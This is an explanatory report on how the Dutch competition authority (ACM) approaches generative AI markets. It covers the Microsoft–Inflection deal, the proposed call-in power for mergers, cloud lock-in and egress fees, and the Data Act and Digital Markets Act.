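# The Dutch competition authority (ACM) on competition in generative AI

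## What is the ACM, and what can it do about AI markets?

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (Autoriteit Consument & Markt, or ACM) is the Dutch regulator for competition and consumer protection. It also sets and enforces extra rules in energy, telecommunications, transport and postal services, where markets do not work well on their own. The Netherlands created it on 1 April 2013 by merging a competition authority, a post and telecommunications regulator and a consumer authority. Its mission is to ensure that markets "work well for all people and businesses", according to the ACM's *Mission and duties*. The ACM's 2026 agenda lists a budget of 131 million euros and a staff of about 850.

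Generative AI is AI that produces new text, images, sound, video or code. A small number of companies, most of them American, supply much of the computing capacity and many of the models behind it, and several operate at more than one stage of production. This gives competition authorities a clear reason to examine it, but the ACM has no report devoted to generative AI. Its views are spread across a merger case, its work on cloud services, its yearly priorities and its submissions to EU institutions. Its legal powers are also general, and lawmakers mostly wrote them with other markets in mind.

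Under the *Establishment Act of the Authority for Consumers and Markets* (2013), a three-member board runs the ACM. The chair serves seven years and the other two members five, and each may serve a second term. Ministers may not give the board instructions about individual cases, and neither the board nor the staff may ask for or accept any. For example, a minister who wanted to attract a large American data centre could not tell the ACM to drop a case against its owner. This independence is limited, however, because the Minister of Economic Affairs supplies the ACM's staff under the same act. The ACM would like more independence, and its annual plan for 2026 lists having its own legal personality among the goals for 2028.

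The ACM combines three kinds of oversight, so the same officials can deal with an AI company in several capacities. Consumer law covers a chatbot that misleads customers, while competition law may cover one that customers cannot avoid because it comes bundled with their office software. The ACM receives more reports than it can investigate. According to ACM's *Our powers*, the authority chooses among them by considering how much economic harm a problem does, how much it matters to society and how best to solve it.

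### The generative AI supply chain

Competition problems can arise at every stage of the supply chain, from chips to the AI services people use. Developers train large models on thousands of specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. A dominant chip supplier could raise prices or give priority to customers who also buy its other products. Few developers own enough chips, so most rent them from cloud providers, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A cloud provider that also makes models could charge rival developers more for compute (the chips and data-centre capacity needed to train and run models) or serve them last.

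A model also needs data to learn from. The owner of a large video site or archive could keep its material for its own models, or license it exclusively to one developer, leaving newcomers without access. Skilled staff are also scarce, since few people have trained a very large model. A big company that hired away most of a start-up's team could remove a competitor without buying it.

Developers use these inputs to build foundation models, large models trained on broad data that companies can adapt to many tasks. If many businesses build on one developer's model, that developer could worsen the terms for those whose products compete with its own. These products are applications such as chatbots and coding assistants. A software company could tie its assistant to a program its customers cannot do without, so that they never try another assistant. Applications reach people through distribution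 channels: phones, browsers, search engines and app stores. The owner of a channel could make its own assistant the default and make others hard to find.

Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and owns both a search engine and a phone operating system. Economists call it vertical integration when one company operates at several stages of the supply chain. It can lower costs, and users may gain from products that work well together. It also gives a company the means and a motive to shut rivals out by denying or worsening their access to inputs or customers, which is called foreclosure. A given company may not do this, and the ACM's tools differ a good deal in how far they would let it find out and intervene.

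### Cartels and abuse of dominance

Dutch and EU competition law forbid companies from making agreements that restrict competition. They also forbid a company with a dominant position from abusing it, though dominance alone is lawful. ACM officials can enter premises, demand documents and copy data, and everyone has a duty to cooperate. If the ACM establishes a violation, it can impose a fine of up to 900,000 euros or 10 percent of affected turnover. It can also order a company to change its conduct, with periodic penalty payments if it doesn't comply, or make binding a remedy that the company has offered.

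The cartel ban would apply to two model developers that fixed prices together, or two cloud providers that agreed not to recruit each other's engineers. It does not apply to a company that acts alone, so the ACM needs the ban on abuse for those cases. That ban in principle covers most of the harms described above, including refusing supply, tying products together and favouring one's own services.

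The ACM came closest to such a case in 2021, when it ordered Apple to change its App Store conditions for providers of dating apps. According to the ACM's *A safe and fair digital economy*, the District Court of Rotterdam upheld the order in 2025, and Apple appealed to the highest administrative court. The case is good evidence that a national authority can take on a very large American company over one narrow part of its business. But four years passed between the order and the court's judgment on the merits, and several generations of AI models were released and replaced in that time. In 2025 the ACM opened another investigation, into a large international software supplier whose business customers may depend on it so heavily that they pay too much. The ACM has not named the company, and its description of the case does not mention AI. But the suspected problem is lock-in, meaning that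 customers cannot leave a supplier without high cost or effort, and the same theory would apply equally well to an AI assistant sold inside business software.

Dominance is hard to prove. The ACM would have to define a market, such as foundation models, and show that one company has durable power in it, even though the leading model may change within months. Dominance would probably be easier to prove in a cloud or chip market. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, can also take over a case by opening its own proceedings, and it often has reason to when the case involves one of the largest technology companies. Abuse cases are also rare in the Netherlands. In *Dominance and Monopolies*, the law firm Pels Rijcken ranks the country among those with the fewest interventions of this kind.

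### Merger control

Under merger control, companies whose turnover exceeds certain notification thresholds must report a merger to the ACM before they carry it out. The ACM can approve the merger, attach conditions or block it. Deals above a second, higher set of thresholds go to the Commission instead.

The ACM could therefore review a cloud provider's acquisition of a sizeable Dutch software company. But the AI deals that worry competition authorities are often different. A start-up may own a valuable model but have almost no sales, so its turnover is a poor measure of what the buyer is getting. The ACM cannot review such a purchase because it lacks a call-in power (the power to review a chosen merger below the thresholds). A bill to create one was still before the lower house of parliament in July 2026, according to BILL's *Wet inroepbevoegdheid ACM*, a page on a legislation-tracking site.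 Minority investments and long-term supply contracts may also escape merger review, because merger rules apply only where one company gains control of another.

### Market studies

By law, the ACM may study any market on its own initiative if it thinks this would help it carry out its tasks, and people and companies must give it the information it reasonably needs for those tasks. It does not have to suspect anyone of breaking the law. In 2025 the ACM started five such studies, none of them on the supply of AI. They covered veterinary services, fixed broadband, hydrogen, supermarket prices and prices set by computers.

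A market study would be the most natural way for the ACM to learn how the generative AI market works. Officials could ask who buys compute from whom, on what terms, and how often customers switch models. A cartel or merger case would reveal only parts of this. However, a market study ends in findings and recommendations, many of them addressed to the legislature. If the ACM found that the market worked badly but nobody in it had broken a rule, it could not order a remedy.

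The ACM wants that power too. Its annual plan for 2026 lists a "New Competition Tool" among the goals for 2028. The Dutch minister calls the tool a power to remedy markets in a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Marktwerking, deregulering en wetgevingskwaliteit* (2026). Members of parliament had asked how a power to impose technical measures differs from a broader power to impose general ones. The difference could be large for AI. A technical measure might oblige cloud providers to make their services work together, whereas a general power might also cover how those providers deal with rival model developers.

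### Investigation under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that imposes conduct rules on gatekeepers, large companies that the Commission designates for particular services. In February 2026 there were seven: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Among other things, they must let other companies' apps work with their operating systems and hardware, and give businesses free access to the data that those businesses generate on the platform. Once the Commission has designated a company's service, the rules apply without the regulator having to prove dominance case by case.

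The ACM gained the power to investigate breaches on 10 March 2025, after the Dutch Senate passed the implementing act (ACM, 2025), but enforcement stayed with the Commission. According to ACM's *Focus op digitale economie 2025* (2025), the ACM takes complaints and investigates, alone or with the Commission, and may request information or, in extreme cases, raid a company's offices. The Commission can then use the findings to order a change of conduct, impose a fine or, if a company keeps breaking the rules, break it up. In May 2025, Euronews (2025) reported that the ACM had begun two such investigations, without disclosing which companies they concerned.

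The law firm Pels Rijcken describes this role as assistance to the Commission. *The Netherlands DMA enforcement paradise*, an academic paper on the Dutch bill, stresses that the bill would give the ACM more powers than the DMA requires, and predicts that the Netherlands will become a significant actor in digital regulation. The two views are compatible. The ACM can decide which complaints from Dutch companies to turn into a file, and a well-prepared file may lead the Commission to act, but the ACM's opinion does not bind gatekeepers.

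In AI, the DMA mainly affects distribution. If a gatekeeper gave its own assistant better access to a phone's functions than it gave a rival's, the ACM could investigate under the rules on operating systems. In February 2026, the DMA did not cover the conduct of Nvidia or of specialised developers such as OpenAI, because they were not gatekeepers. The DMA's list of services includes cloud computing but has no separate entry for foundation models. The ACM has joined the Commission in a team investigating cloud services under the DMA, the first time the two have worked together in this way.

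### Supervision of the Data Act

The ACM has had the power to enforce the Data Act, an EU law, since 21 November 2025. The law gives users of smart devices, such as cars and solar-panel inverters, a right to the data the devices collect and lets them share it with a company of their choice. It also aims to remove obstacles that keep customers from switching cloud providers or combining services from several.

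Easier switching between compute providers would directly help AI developers that rent their compute, because they have less bargaining power if moving their data and software would take months. Access to device data could help a Dutch company that trains models to predict when machines will fail, but it would do little for a developer of general language models, which learn mainly from text, images and code that no smart device produces.

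The more serious limit is that the ACM enforces the Data Act only among cloud providers and device makers headquartered in the Netherlands, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google are headquartered elsewhere. Their Dutch customers can complain to the ACM, which exchanges complaints with other European regulators. The ACM's direct authority therefore covers the smaller Dutch providers, which easier switching is partly meant to help. Where personal data is involved, the Dutch Data Protection Authority enforces the provisions connected with privacy law. On 15 May 2026 the ACM published guidelines on data sharing for makers and sellers of smart devices. Separate guidelines on data processing services, which include cloud services, will follow later.

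### Competition between AI suppliers and the use of AI by others

All of these tools could apply to companies that sell chips, compute, models or AI applications. But most of what the ACM has published about AI concerns businesses such as airlines, shops and banks using it on their customers. According to the ACM's *Study into oversight of algorithmic applications*, its 2020 position paper on algorithms covers businesses' use of AI and ways to investigate violations involving algorithms. In September 2026 the ACM called for more openness about computer-set prices after finding that some airline seats had 35 different prices (Darroch, 2026, *Market watchdog calls for transparency on AI in price setting*). Two months later, the ACM and the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that customer-service chatbots often fall short, and issued a first version of guidance for the organisations that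 use them (Nieuws.nl, 2026).

The airline study is relevant to competition between airlines, since travellers who cannot compare prices cannot knowingly choose the cheaper airline over its rivals. Who makes the pricing software, and whether its makers compete with one another, is a separate question. Similarly, a chatbot can serve customers badly whether the market has one chatbot supplier or fifty.

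The ACM's plans for 2026 have the same emphasis. Its agenda mentions generative AI by name twice, once for the guidance on chatbots and once as a tool the ACM wants to use in its own work. The longer February 2026 paper on the digital economy mentions that search engines now include AI services. It discusses this in connection with disinformation and the health of public debate, although the change could well interest a competition authority too.

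## Why did the ACM want Microsoft's deal with Inflection investigated?

In March 2024 Microsoft hired a large share of the staff of Inflection, an American AI start-up, including two of its three founders, without buying the company. It also obtained rights to Inflection's AI model and to Pi, a chatbot that offered users emotional support and advice. *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval?*, an account of the case by the law firm Bird & Bird, values the deal at 650 million dollars and describes the rights as a non-exclusive licence. Inflection could therefore still license its technology to others, but it had lost most of the people who could develop it further. On 19 March it announced that it would move into a different line of business.

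The ACM regarded the deal as an acquisition but could not examine it itself, so it asked the European Commission to do so. By September, it was clear that the Commission could not examine it either.

### The loss of a new competitor

The ACM was concerned that Microsoft had removed a young rival. It pointed out in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* that both companies were active in AI chatbots and that Inflection's Pi had quickly gained many users. If Inflection stopped competing, consumers and businesses would have fewer chatbots to choose from. The ACM also feared that innovation would suffer and that fewer newcomers would enter the market. It described chatbots as one of several affected markets but did not name the others.

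This argument is common in merger control, and it depends on facts that only an investigation could supply. The loss of Pi matters most if dissatisfied users might have switched between it and Microsoft's own chatbot, and less if people used Pi for company and Microsoft's product for work. An investigator would also have to consider what Inflection would have done without the deal. Training large models is expensive, and if Inflection could not pay for its next one, it would not have remained much of a competitor. The ACM published no market shares or numbers of Dutch users with its statement.

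Martijn Snoep, then chair of the ACM's board, said an investigation was necessary because it "remains to be seen" whether Microsoft's stronger position would have bad consequences in the Netherlands. The ACM did not claim to have found harm.

### A 650-million-dollar deal below the thresholds

Under Article 29 of the Dutch Competition Act, companies must notify the ACM of a merger if their combined turnover was more than 150 million euros in the previous calendar year and at least two of them each had turnover of at least 30 million euros in the Netherlands. Microsoft's turnover alone is enough to meet the first threshold, but the second requires another company with at least 30 million euros in Dutch turnover.

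Suppose a start-up like Inflection earned 5 million euros a year in the Netherlands. That would be 25 million short of the 30 million euro turnover threshold, so the ACM could not review the deal. The price makes no difference. At the time, 650 million dollars was roughly 600 million euros, or twenty times the threshold, but even a price of 6 billion would not have brought the deal within the law. To reach the threshold, a start-up that charged 20 euros a month for its chatbot would need 125,000 Dutch subscribers for a full year.

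### The request to Brussels and the Illumina/Grail ruling

The deal also fell below the EU's thresholds, but Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation seemed to allow a review anyway. It lets member states ask the Commission to review a smaller merger that affects trade between them and threatens to harm competition in the states that ask. Lawyers often call it the "Dutch clause", because the Netherlands had no merger control of its own when the EU adopted it. In 2021 the Commission began to accept requests even from countries whose merger rules did not cover the deal. It wanted to catch "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a promising small one and so removes a future competitor.

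According to the Commission's statement on Inflection, reproduced in IEU Monitoring (2024), the Commission requested information from both companies and concluded in July 2024 that the deal met the criteria of Article 22. It then invited member states to send requests, and seven did, including the Netherlands. The ACM had its own reasons for making a request, but it was also responding to this invitation.

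On 3 September 2024, before the Commission had formally accepted the requests, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on another merger, the purchase of Grail by Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines. Grail was developing a blood test for cancer and had no sales in the EU, but the Commission had taken up the case at the request of France and several other countries, including the Netherlands. The Court held that a country with its own merger rules cannot refer a deal to the Commission if those rules do not cover it. It also told the Commission not to encourage such requests, as Foo reported for Reuters. None of the seven countries had power over the Inflection deal, and all of them withdrew.

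Microsoft later reported the deal to the Commission anyway, because the DMA obliges gatekeepers to report planned mergers that involve digital services. Bird & Bird describe this as the restart of an EU review, which is an overstatement. The duty gives the Commission information about a deal but no power to block it. Microsoft also maintained that its arrangements with Inflection were not a merger.

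### When hiring people amounts to a takeover

Microsoft's objection deserves an answer, because competition for skilled staff is normally good. In 2010 the US Department of Justice took action against Google, Apple and other companies for agreeing not to recruit each other's employees. An authority that wants to treat some hiring as a takeover therefore has to explain how it differs from ordinary recruitment.

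The Commission's reason was that Microsoft had taken over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots while Inflection turned to something else. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reasoned that by hiring the core team, Microsoft had acquired its collective know-how, which in the CMA's view "may be sufficient to constitute an enterprise". The ACM called the deal an acquisition but did not say how much of a team a company would have to hire for a deal to count as one, or whether hiring without a licence would be enough.

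UK merger law does not rely on turnover alone, so the CMA was able to review the deal. It opened an investigation in July 2024 and cleared the deal in early September after finding no harm to competition. In November 2024, the German authority, the Bundeskartellamt, agreed that the deal was a merger, and the price exceeded Germany's threshold of 400 million euros. But German law also requires the target to have substantial operations in Germany. The Bundeskartellamt found that Inflection had none, so it had no power to decide whether the deal was harmful.

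The British decision is the best evidence on whether the deal harmed competition, and it counts against the ACM's fear. It covers only the UK, but Pi was the same product in both countries and faced mostly the same American rivals, so its loss would probably not have hurt Dutch users more than British ones. The decision does support the ACM on procedure, since the CMA examined a deal of this kind and reached a conclusion within about two months.

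### Abuse of dominance as an alternative

Snoep also said that the ability to assess such acquisitions and prevent market power "does not exist at this moment". Taken literally, this was too strong. In March 2023 the Court of Justice had ruled in *Towercast* that a national authority may examine a merger afterwards as a possible abuse of dominance, if the merger fell below the thresholds and no authority had reviewed it beforehand.

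Under Article 24(2) of the Dutch Competition Act, carrying out a merger previously did not count as abuse. The legislature has since scrapped that provision. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag*, a list of parliamentary questions about the call-in bill, members asked what Dutch practice had been since the repeal.

Snoep was close to the truth about the Inflection deal, because *Towercast* would probably not have helped. The ruling applies when a company that already dominates a market takes control of another company in it. The authority must show that the purchase substantially impeded competition, not just that it somewhat strengthened the buyer's position. In early 2024 the best-known chatbot was OpenAI's ChatGPT. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, but the ACM would have struggled to prove that Microsoft itself dominated chatbots. Microsoft's strength in office software would have counted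 only if the ACM could connect it to Inflection's market. An abuse case also comes after the deal, when the engineers have settled into their new jobs and no authority can order them back.

### How a call-in power would work

The ACM had wanted a call-in power for some time, and the Inflection case gave it a prominent example. In October 2024, a month after the ACM withdrew its request, the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) adopted a motion asking the government to introduce one, according to a House document. Julian Bushoff, a member for the party PRO, then drafted a bill, which the House passed on 22 September 2026.

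Bushoff explained the procedure in a debate that month, according to the transcript on BILL. Once the companies report a merger or it becomes public, the ACM has four weeks to ask for more information. After receiving that information, it has another four weeks to decide whether to call the deal in. If it does, the ordinary merger procedure follows, and the companies can challenge the decision. The ACM would find deals through public announcements and tips from third parties. Companies could also come forward if they wanted certainty.

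According to Rijksoverheid's *Aanpassing mededingingswet* (2026), the ACM could call in a deal if one of the companies had a turnover of at least 50 million euros. The House also raised the threshold for compulsory notification from 30 million to 75 million euros for each of the two companies. Bühler had proposed this increase in *Amendement van het lid Bühler* (2026) because the earlier figure was more than twenty years old. The table shows what would change if Microsoft bought a company outright in a deal below the EU thresholds.

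| Target's yearly turnover in the Netherlands | Current law | Bill as passed by the House |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million euros | The ACM cannot review the deal | The ACM may call it in |
| 60 million euros | The companies must notify it | The ACM may call it in |
| 100 million euros | The companies must notify it | The companies must notify it |

The ACM would be able to review purchases of small start-ups, but it would have to find for itself some medium-sized takeovers that companies must report today. The floor of 50 million euros hardly matters when the buyer is a large technology company, which meets it on its own. The floor matters more when small businesses merge, and Bushoff conceded that it leaves blind spots.

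A call-in power would also let the ACM refer such deals to the European Commission again. In Illumina/Grail, the Court objected that the countries making the request could not review the merger themselves. A country with a call-in power can, so it may examine a deal or refer it to the Commission. Italy has already used its call-in power to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares out AI chips among different jobs. The Commission approved the purchase in December 2024. Nvidia challenged the referral in the EU's General Court.

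Bird & Bird list eight EU countries that already have call-in powers, so a deal like Microsoft's could reach the Commission without a Dutch request. But Article 22 concerns harm in the countries that make the request. If Italy alone refers a deal, the Commission may not consider the effects on Dutch users.

### The objections to the bill

Business groups and lawyers criticised the proposal during a public consultation in 2025. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, argued in its *Public consultation on Call-in Powers Act* (2025) that existing law was sufficient. It saw no evidence that killer acquisitions were becoming more common, and cited research that found buyers often expand the products they acquire.

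CCIA Europe's main practical objection was legal uncertainty. The draft let the ACM call in mergers that might significantly harm competition, and CCIA Europe thought this too vague for companies to tell whether their deals could be called in. It also feared that the EU would end up with 27 different systems. Sweden, for example, sets no time limit for calling in a deal, whereas Italy and Denmark set strict ones. If this deterred buyers, start-ups would sell for less and early investors would have less reason to fund them.

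The competition-law committee of the Dutch bar (Nederlandse Orde van Advocaten) shared the concern about certainty in *Wet inroepbevoegdheid Autoriteit Consument & Markt (ACM)* (2025), objecting that the draft had no clear test and no limit on the kinds of merger it covered. The employers' federations VNO-NCW and MKB-Nederland asked Bushoff to drop the bill. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, was also somewhat critical, according to Bird & Bird's *Update on Dutch call-in power*, and the ACM responded to its remarks.

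Bushoff then added a turnover floor of 30 million euros to his bill, and the House later raised it to 50 million. He told the House that the ACM itself had argued for a floor, because it expected that it could still examine most of the deals it wanted to. He also pointed out that the test was not new, since the ACM and the Commission already assess whether each merger they review could significantly impede competition.

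This answers much of the complaint for smaller companies, because a merger in which neither side reaches 50 million euros is now safe. A large technology company gains less, because it exceeds the floor in every deal it makes, but with fixed deadlines it at least knows how long the uncertainty can last. Neither change brings Dutch law closer to that of other countries.

CCIA Europe had also asked for a condition that the target be active in the Netherlands or have concrete plans to enter the Dutch market. A similar condition in Germany prevented the Bundeskartellamt from reviewing the Inflection deal, even though the deal met the German price threshold. A strict Dutch condition could prevent the ACM from reviewing acquisitions of the start-ups it is concerned about. Without a condition, the ACM could call in a deal with little connection to the Netherlands, although it would still have to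 show harm to competition there before blocking it.

In the House, Nanninga, a member for the party JA21, called the power a dragnet over the whole economy and said that start-ups and investors had told her it would harm them. Bushoff replied that the number of mergers had not fallen in other European countries after they introduced similar powers. Nanninga objected that statistics leave out companies that are never founded. A count of mergers could easily miss a small effect of that kind, but if call-in powers deterred many buyers, the number of deals should have fallen.

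She would have preferred a power limited to sectors with known problems. Bushoff answered that nobody can tell in advance which sectors those will be, and AI chatbots support his point. ChatGPT was less than sixteen months old when Microsoft made its deal with Inflection, so a list of problem sectors from 2022 is unlikely to have included chatbots.

However, the bill had support mainly for reasons other than AI. Members spoke mostly about vets, childcare and family doctors, where chains have bought up many small practices. *Ik wil niet dat een kleine groep aandeelhouders profiteert van de zorg* (ten Houte de Lange, 2026) presents the bill as an attempt to address private equity in health care. When the House voted, the bill still needed the Senate's approval, and the ministry expected the law to take effect in 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Autoriteit kan ook kleinere overnames beoordelen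 door nieuwe wet* (2026).

### Partnerships without a takeover

A call-in power would not cover minority investments, and Bushoff assured the House that investors would remain free to take a stake in a company. The best-known example in AI is Microsoft's $13 billion partnership with OpenAI. The Commission could not review it without first finding "a change of control on a lasting basis", a spokesperson said in Fortune (2024). Lower turnover thresholds would not have removed that requirement.

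In April 2024, the CMA invited comments on Amazon's partnership with Anthropic and Microsoft's with the French developer Mistral, as well as on the Inflection deal. The ACM's statement on Inflection does not discuss these partnerships, and its reasoning would be hard to apply to them. Inflection gave up its old business, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral went on developing models and offering their own chatbots. An authority worried about those partnerships would need a different argument, for instance that a developer competes less hard with its investor, or that the investor's cloud gives its partner compute that rivals cannot get. The EU's Merger Guidelines, on which the ACM has made submissions, help with such questions only once an authority has established that there is a merger.

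## What does the ACM say about dependence on cloud services and data?

Most AI developers rent their compute from cloud providers, which the ACM has examined in far more detail than any AI deal. Its fullest account is *Market Study Cloud services*, published in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. That study dealt with competition, while the ACM's more recent work also covers the risk of relying on American suppliers.

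### The 2022 market study

The ACM began the study in the spring of 2021. It interviewed 11 cloud providers, as well as IT managers and trade associations, and then sent written questions. Nine providers and 15 chief information officers responded. The ACM acknowledged that 15 officers were too few to be representative. It did not define a market in the legal sense or decide whether any company was dominant.

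Cloud services come in three layers. Infrastructure services provide storage and computing power. Platform services, such as databases and machine-learning tools, are what developers use to build applications. Software services are finished products such as email. The ACM focused on infrastructure and platforms, where it found the market most concentrated.

The ACM estimated from the providers' 2020 revenues that Microsoft had 40 to 45 percent of the Dutch cloud market and Amazon 30 to 35 percent. In the EU, each had 35 to 40 percent. Google and Oracle each had 5 to 10 percent in both markets. These estimates cover all three layers except office software, and are rough because providers record their revenues differently.

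Amazon, Microsoft and Google have a combined European share of 70 to 85 percent, according to *Towards digital autonomy in the cloud, one step at a time*, a speech by Paul de Bijl (2026) as the ACM's chief economist. The ACM's estimates for 2020 add up to 75 to 90 percent for the same companies. The two figures may be based on different definitions, so they do not show a decline. De Bijl put the largest European competitors at about two percent.

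The ACM expected the cloud market to stay concentrated. Large data centres are cheaper to run per server, and software makers build for the biggest clouds because most customers are there. Google had lost money on its cloud business for 11 years, which few newcomers could afford. Providers also made more than 35 acquisitions, worth over 42.5 billion euros, between 2018 and 2020 to get what they lacked.

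### How customers become locked in

Lock-in begins with free credits. In 2022 Amazon and Google gave start-ups credits of up to 100,000 dollars, and Microsoft up to 150,000. A start-up that accepts them pays nothing at first and can upload its data for free. Its engineers then build the product with the provider's own databases and tools, which work well together. Many of these tools run only in that provider's cloud, and they exchange data through interfaces (APIs) that differ between providers.

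Suppose the start-up wants to leave the provider after three years. It has to replace each tool, rewrite the code that connects them and retrain its staff. Because the tools depend on one another, it may have to move several together. It also has to pay egress fees, which providers charge for taking data out. By then the credits have run out, and the provider can raise its prices without immediately losing the customer.

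The table shows what moving 100 terabytes out of five European clouds would have cost at the prices the ACM listed for May 2022.

| Provider | Approximate egress fee for 100 terabytes |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 7,800 dollars |
| Google | 6,700 dollars |
| Microsoft | 6,400 dollars |
| OVHcloud | 1,000 euros |
| Oracle | 765 dollars |

The ACM heard of customers who would have to spend millions to switch, in part because of egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their cloud. But at five cents per gigabyte, a company would have to move 20,000 terabytes to be charged a million dollars. For most customers, rewriting the software probably costs much more than the fees. The fees do more harm to customers who want to combine two clouds, because these customers pay every time data moves between them.

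The ACM doubted that cloud customers can protect themselves by comparing long-term costs before they choose a provider. Someone buying a printer can estimate the cost of cartridges, but a company cannot easily predict which of a provider's hundred or more services it will need, or what they will cost. The ACM also thought that the worst effects might still be to come. While the market is growing fast, providers have to keep improving their services to win new customers, but that pressure weakens once most companies have chosen a cloud.

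The ACM's other main concern was that a provider could use its strength in one layer to strengthen its position in another. A company with indispensable office software could make that software expensive to run on a rival's cloud. A company with a large cloud could steer customers towards its own tools, and could see from usage data which outside products were growing fast enough to be worth copying or buying. Some customers also compete with their supplier. Netflix, for example, runs on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon has its own streaming service.

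### The providers' replies

Several providers told the ACM that lock-in was limited because many customers use more than one cloud. The ACM replied that these customers mostly use each cloud for different tasks. A company that keeps its email with one provider and its data analysis with another can freely choose a provider for a new task, but it may still be unable to move its existing tasks.

Amazon defended charging for data that leaves its cloud but not for data that enters. It argued that it can recover the one-off cost of taking data in through its storage prices, whereas some customers never take data out and others do so a million times. This is a good reason to charge for each transfer out, but it does not explain the size of the fee. The three largest providers charged five to ten times as much as Oracle and OVHcloud, although their size should get them cheaper bandwidth. The ACM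 suspected that the fees included a substantial margin, but it did not investigate whether they were reasonable.

Some providers argued that a cloud service and the infrastructure beneath it are a single product, so selling them together is not tying. The ACM did not settle this point, which would be central to an abuse case. Microsoft said that most of its customers were still moving from their own servers to the cloud and thought little about moving between clouds. If so, providers had little reason to make leaving easier, because customers were not choosing them on that basis.

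In early 2022 competitors complained to the European Commission that Microsoft's software licence terms made Office more expensive to use on their clouds. In May Microsoft accepted part of the criticism and announced changes.

A later survey partly supports the providers. For ACM's *Data Act Cloud* (2026), researchers questioned 420 business users between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 172 who had tried to switch, 120 succeeded. Just over half of those who switched found it fairly easy, although 53 percent said their old provider had made it difficult and about 40 percent had to pay that provider. But 320 of the 420 worked at firms with fewer than 50 employees, and only ten at firms with more than 250. A small firm that moves its files and email has little code to rewrite, so the survey is weak evidence about companies that build software in the cloud.

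### The Data Act's switching rules

A year after the market study, the ACM completed a follow-up investigation into barriers to switching cloud services. According to its *European Data Act to make it easier to switch cloud services*, the ACM was uncertain whether competition law could remove these barriers across the market and reasonably quickly. It saw more promise in the Data Act and the DMA.

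The Data Act addresses several of the steps that lock customers in. The Commission's proposal of February 2022 required contracts to set out the customer's right to switch, and required providers to remove commercial and technical obstacles and keep the service running during the move. Providers also had to support common standards or, where none existed, hand over the data in a usable format. They could charge no more than the direct cost of switching, and nothing from three years after the law entered into force. The act as adopted bans switching charges from 12 January 2027.

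These rules would spare the start-up described above the egress fees for switching clouds and make its data easier to move. Its engineers would still have to replace the tools that exist only in the old cloud.

The ACM welcomed the draft Data Act but thought it did too little for customers who want to use several clouds together. In its *Proposal to enhance the draft Data Act*, it argued that providers should publish their APIs and charge only their costs when data moves between clouds in daily use. The final act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, is also meant to make such exchanges easier.

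Few customers were ready to use these rights. In the ACM's survey, 44 percent had never heard of the Data Act, though the survey ended eight months before the act began to apply. The ACM's enforcement also does not cover the three largest providers.

### The investigation of Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds

The DMA could bind the large American providers directly. In 2022 the ACM expected the Commission to designate at least Amazon, Microsoft and Google as gatekeepers. The Commission did so, but the DMA's rules did not cover Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. According to the ACM's *Focus op Digitale Economie 2026* (2026), a joint team from the Commission and the ACM is examining whether they should. BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators to which the ACM belongs, has called for the designation of cloud gatekeepers.

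The team is also considering which DMA rules might need to change. Those changes could matter as much as the designation. The DMA forbids gatekeepers to restrict switching, but in 2022 the ACM found it unclear whether that covered egress fees or technical restrictions. In July 2026 the Commission was still exploring the designation of two cloud providers, according to *Towards digital autonomy*, a joint report by the ACM and the Dutch regulators for financial markets, data protection, banking and digital infrastructure.

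The ACM planned two further pieces of work for 2026. One is a study of the problems organisations face when they try to move some or all of their IT to a Dutch or European provider, and the problems those providers face in offering an alternative. The study is meant to produce recommendations for policymakers, and the ACM may follow it with its own investigations.

The ACM still has to finish its investigation of the unnamed business-software supplier, which may also have imposed unfair terms on dependent customers. If the ACM proves abuse, competition law will have been of some use against lock-in, at least for that supplier's customers.

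### Digital autonomy and joint purchasing

In 2022 the ACM considered geopolitics only where it affected competition, but by January 2026 its position had changed. In *Staat van de Markt 2026* (2026), its report on competition in the Dutch economy, the ACM warned that dependence on a few non-European cloud providers creates strategic risks as well as market power. It called for active direction at national and European level to reduce that dependence step by step.

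De Bijl considers competition enforcement inadequate because American law can require providers to hand over European customers' data, and American sanctions can force them to cut customers off. More competition between Amazon and Microsoft would remove neither risk, since the same laws apply to both.

De Bijl also described a coordination problem in which European providers cannot grow without customers, but customers stay away because these providers offer fewer services. He proposed that the government buy at least five percent of its yearly cloud capacity from European providers. A government that spent 200 million euros a year would guarantee them 10 million. He said that the exact percentage did not matter, as long as the commitment was feasible.

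The five regulators took up the same idea in July 2026 in their joint report, *De route naar digitale autonomie*. By digital autonomy they mean that organisations can choose their IT suppliers freely and switch when they need to, not that Europe must make everything itself. They recommend that public authorities buy cloud services jointly and act as launch customers, whose early orders help a new supplier grow. They also recommend that authorities and companies treat autonomy as a measure of quality in tenders, alongside price and functionality. A tender could require open standards, a workable exit plan and storage in a particular place. It should also describe what the buyer needs without naming a product, so that European suppliers can bid.

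For vital processes, such as payments, the regulators want the law to require a European fallback. They do not impose any new obligations themselves.

The ACM encourages companies to buy together, although agreements between competitors are a competition authority's usual target. The regulators give the example of banks that jointly buy from a European provider that is still too small. The orders would let the provider expand and lower its costs, and the banks would gain another supplier. The regulators think the Competition Act leaves ample room for this and that companies hold back mainly because they are unsure of the rules. The ACM has offered them guidance.

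The ACM takes a similar view of cooperation between suppliers. When seven Dutch cloud companies formed an alliance in 2026, Snoep said such alliances can create players better able to compete with large American providers (DutchNews.nl, 2026). This argument is convincing while the members are small, but if they came to hold much of the market, the same cooperation could keep prices high.

The regulators accept that under the policy buyers may have to pay more or do without some features for a time, but they do not estimate how much more. DutchNews.nl reported that governments and large companies worry about disruption if they move to smaller providers.

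### Wider access to data

The ACM argues for sharing data because many companies can analyse the same data at once. If only the manufacturer of a machine can see how it performs, other companies cannot use that information to offer better maintenance or save energy. The ACM thinks that data is unevenly distributed in practice and that this holds back innovation.

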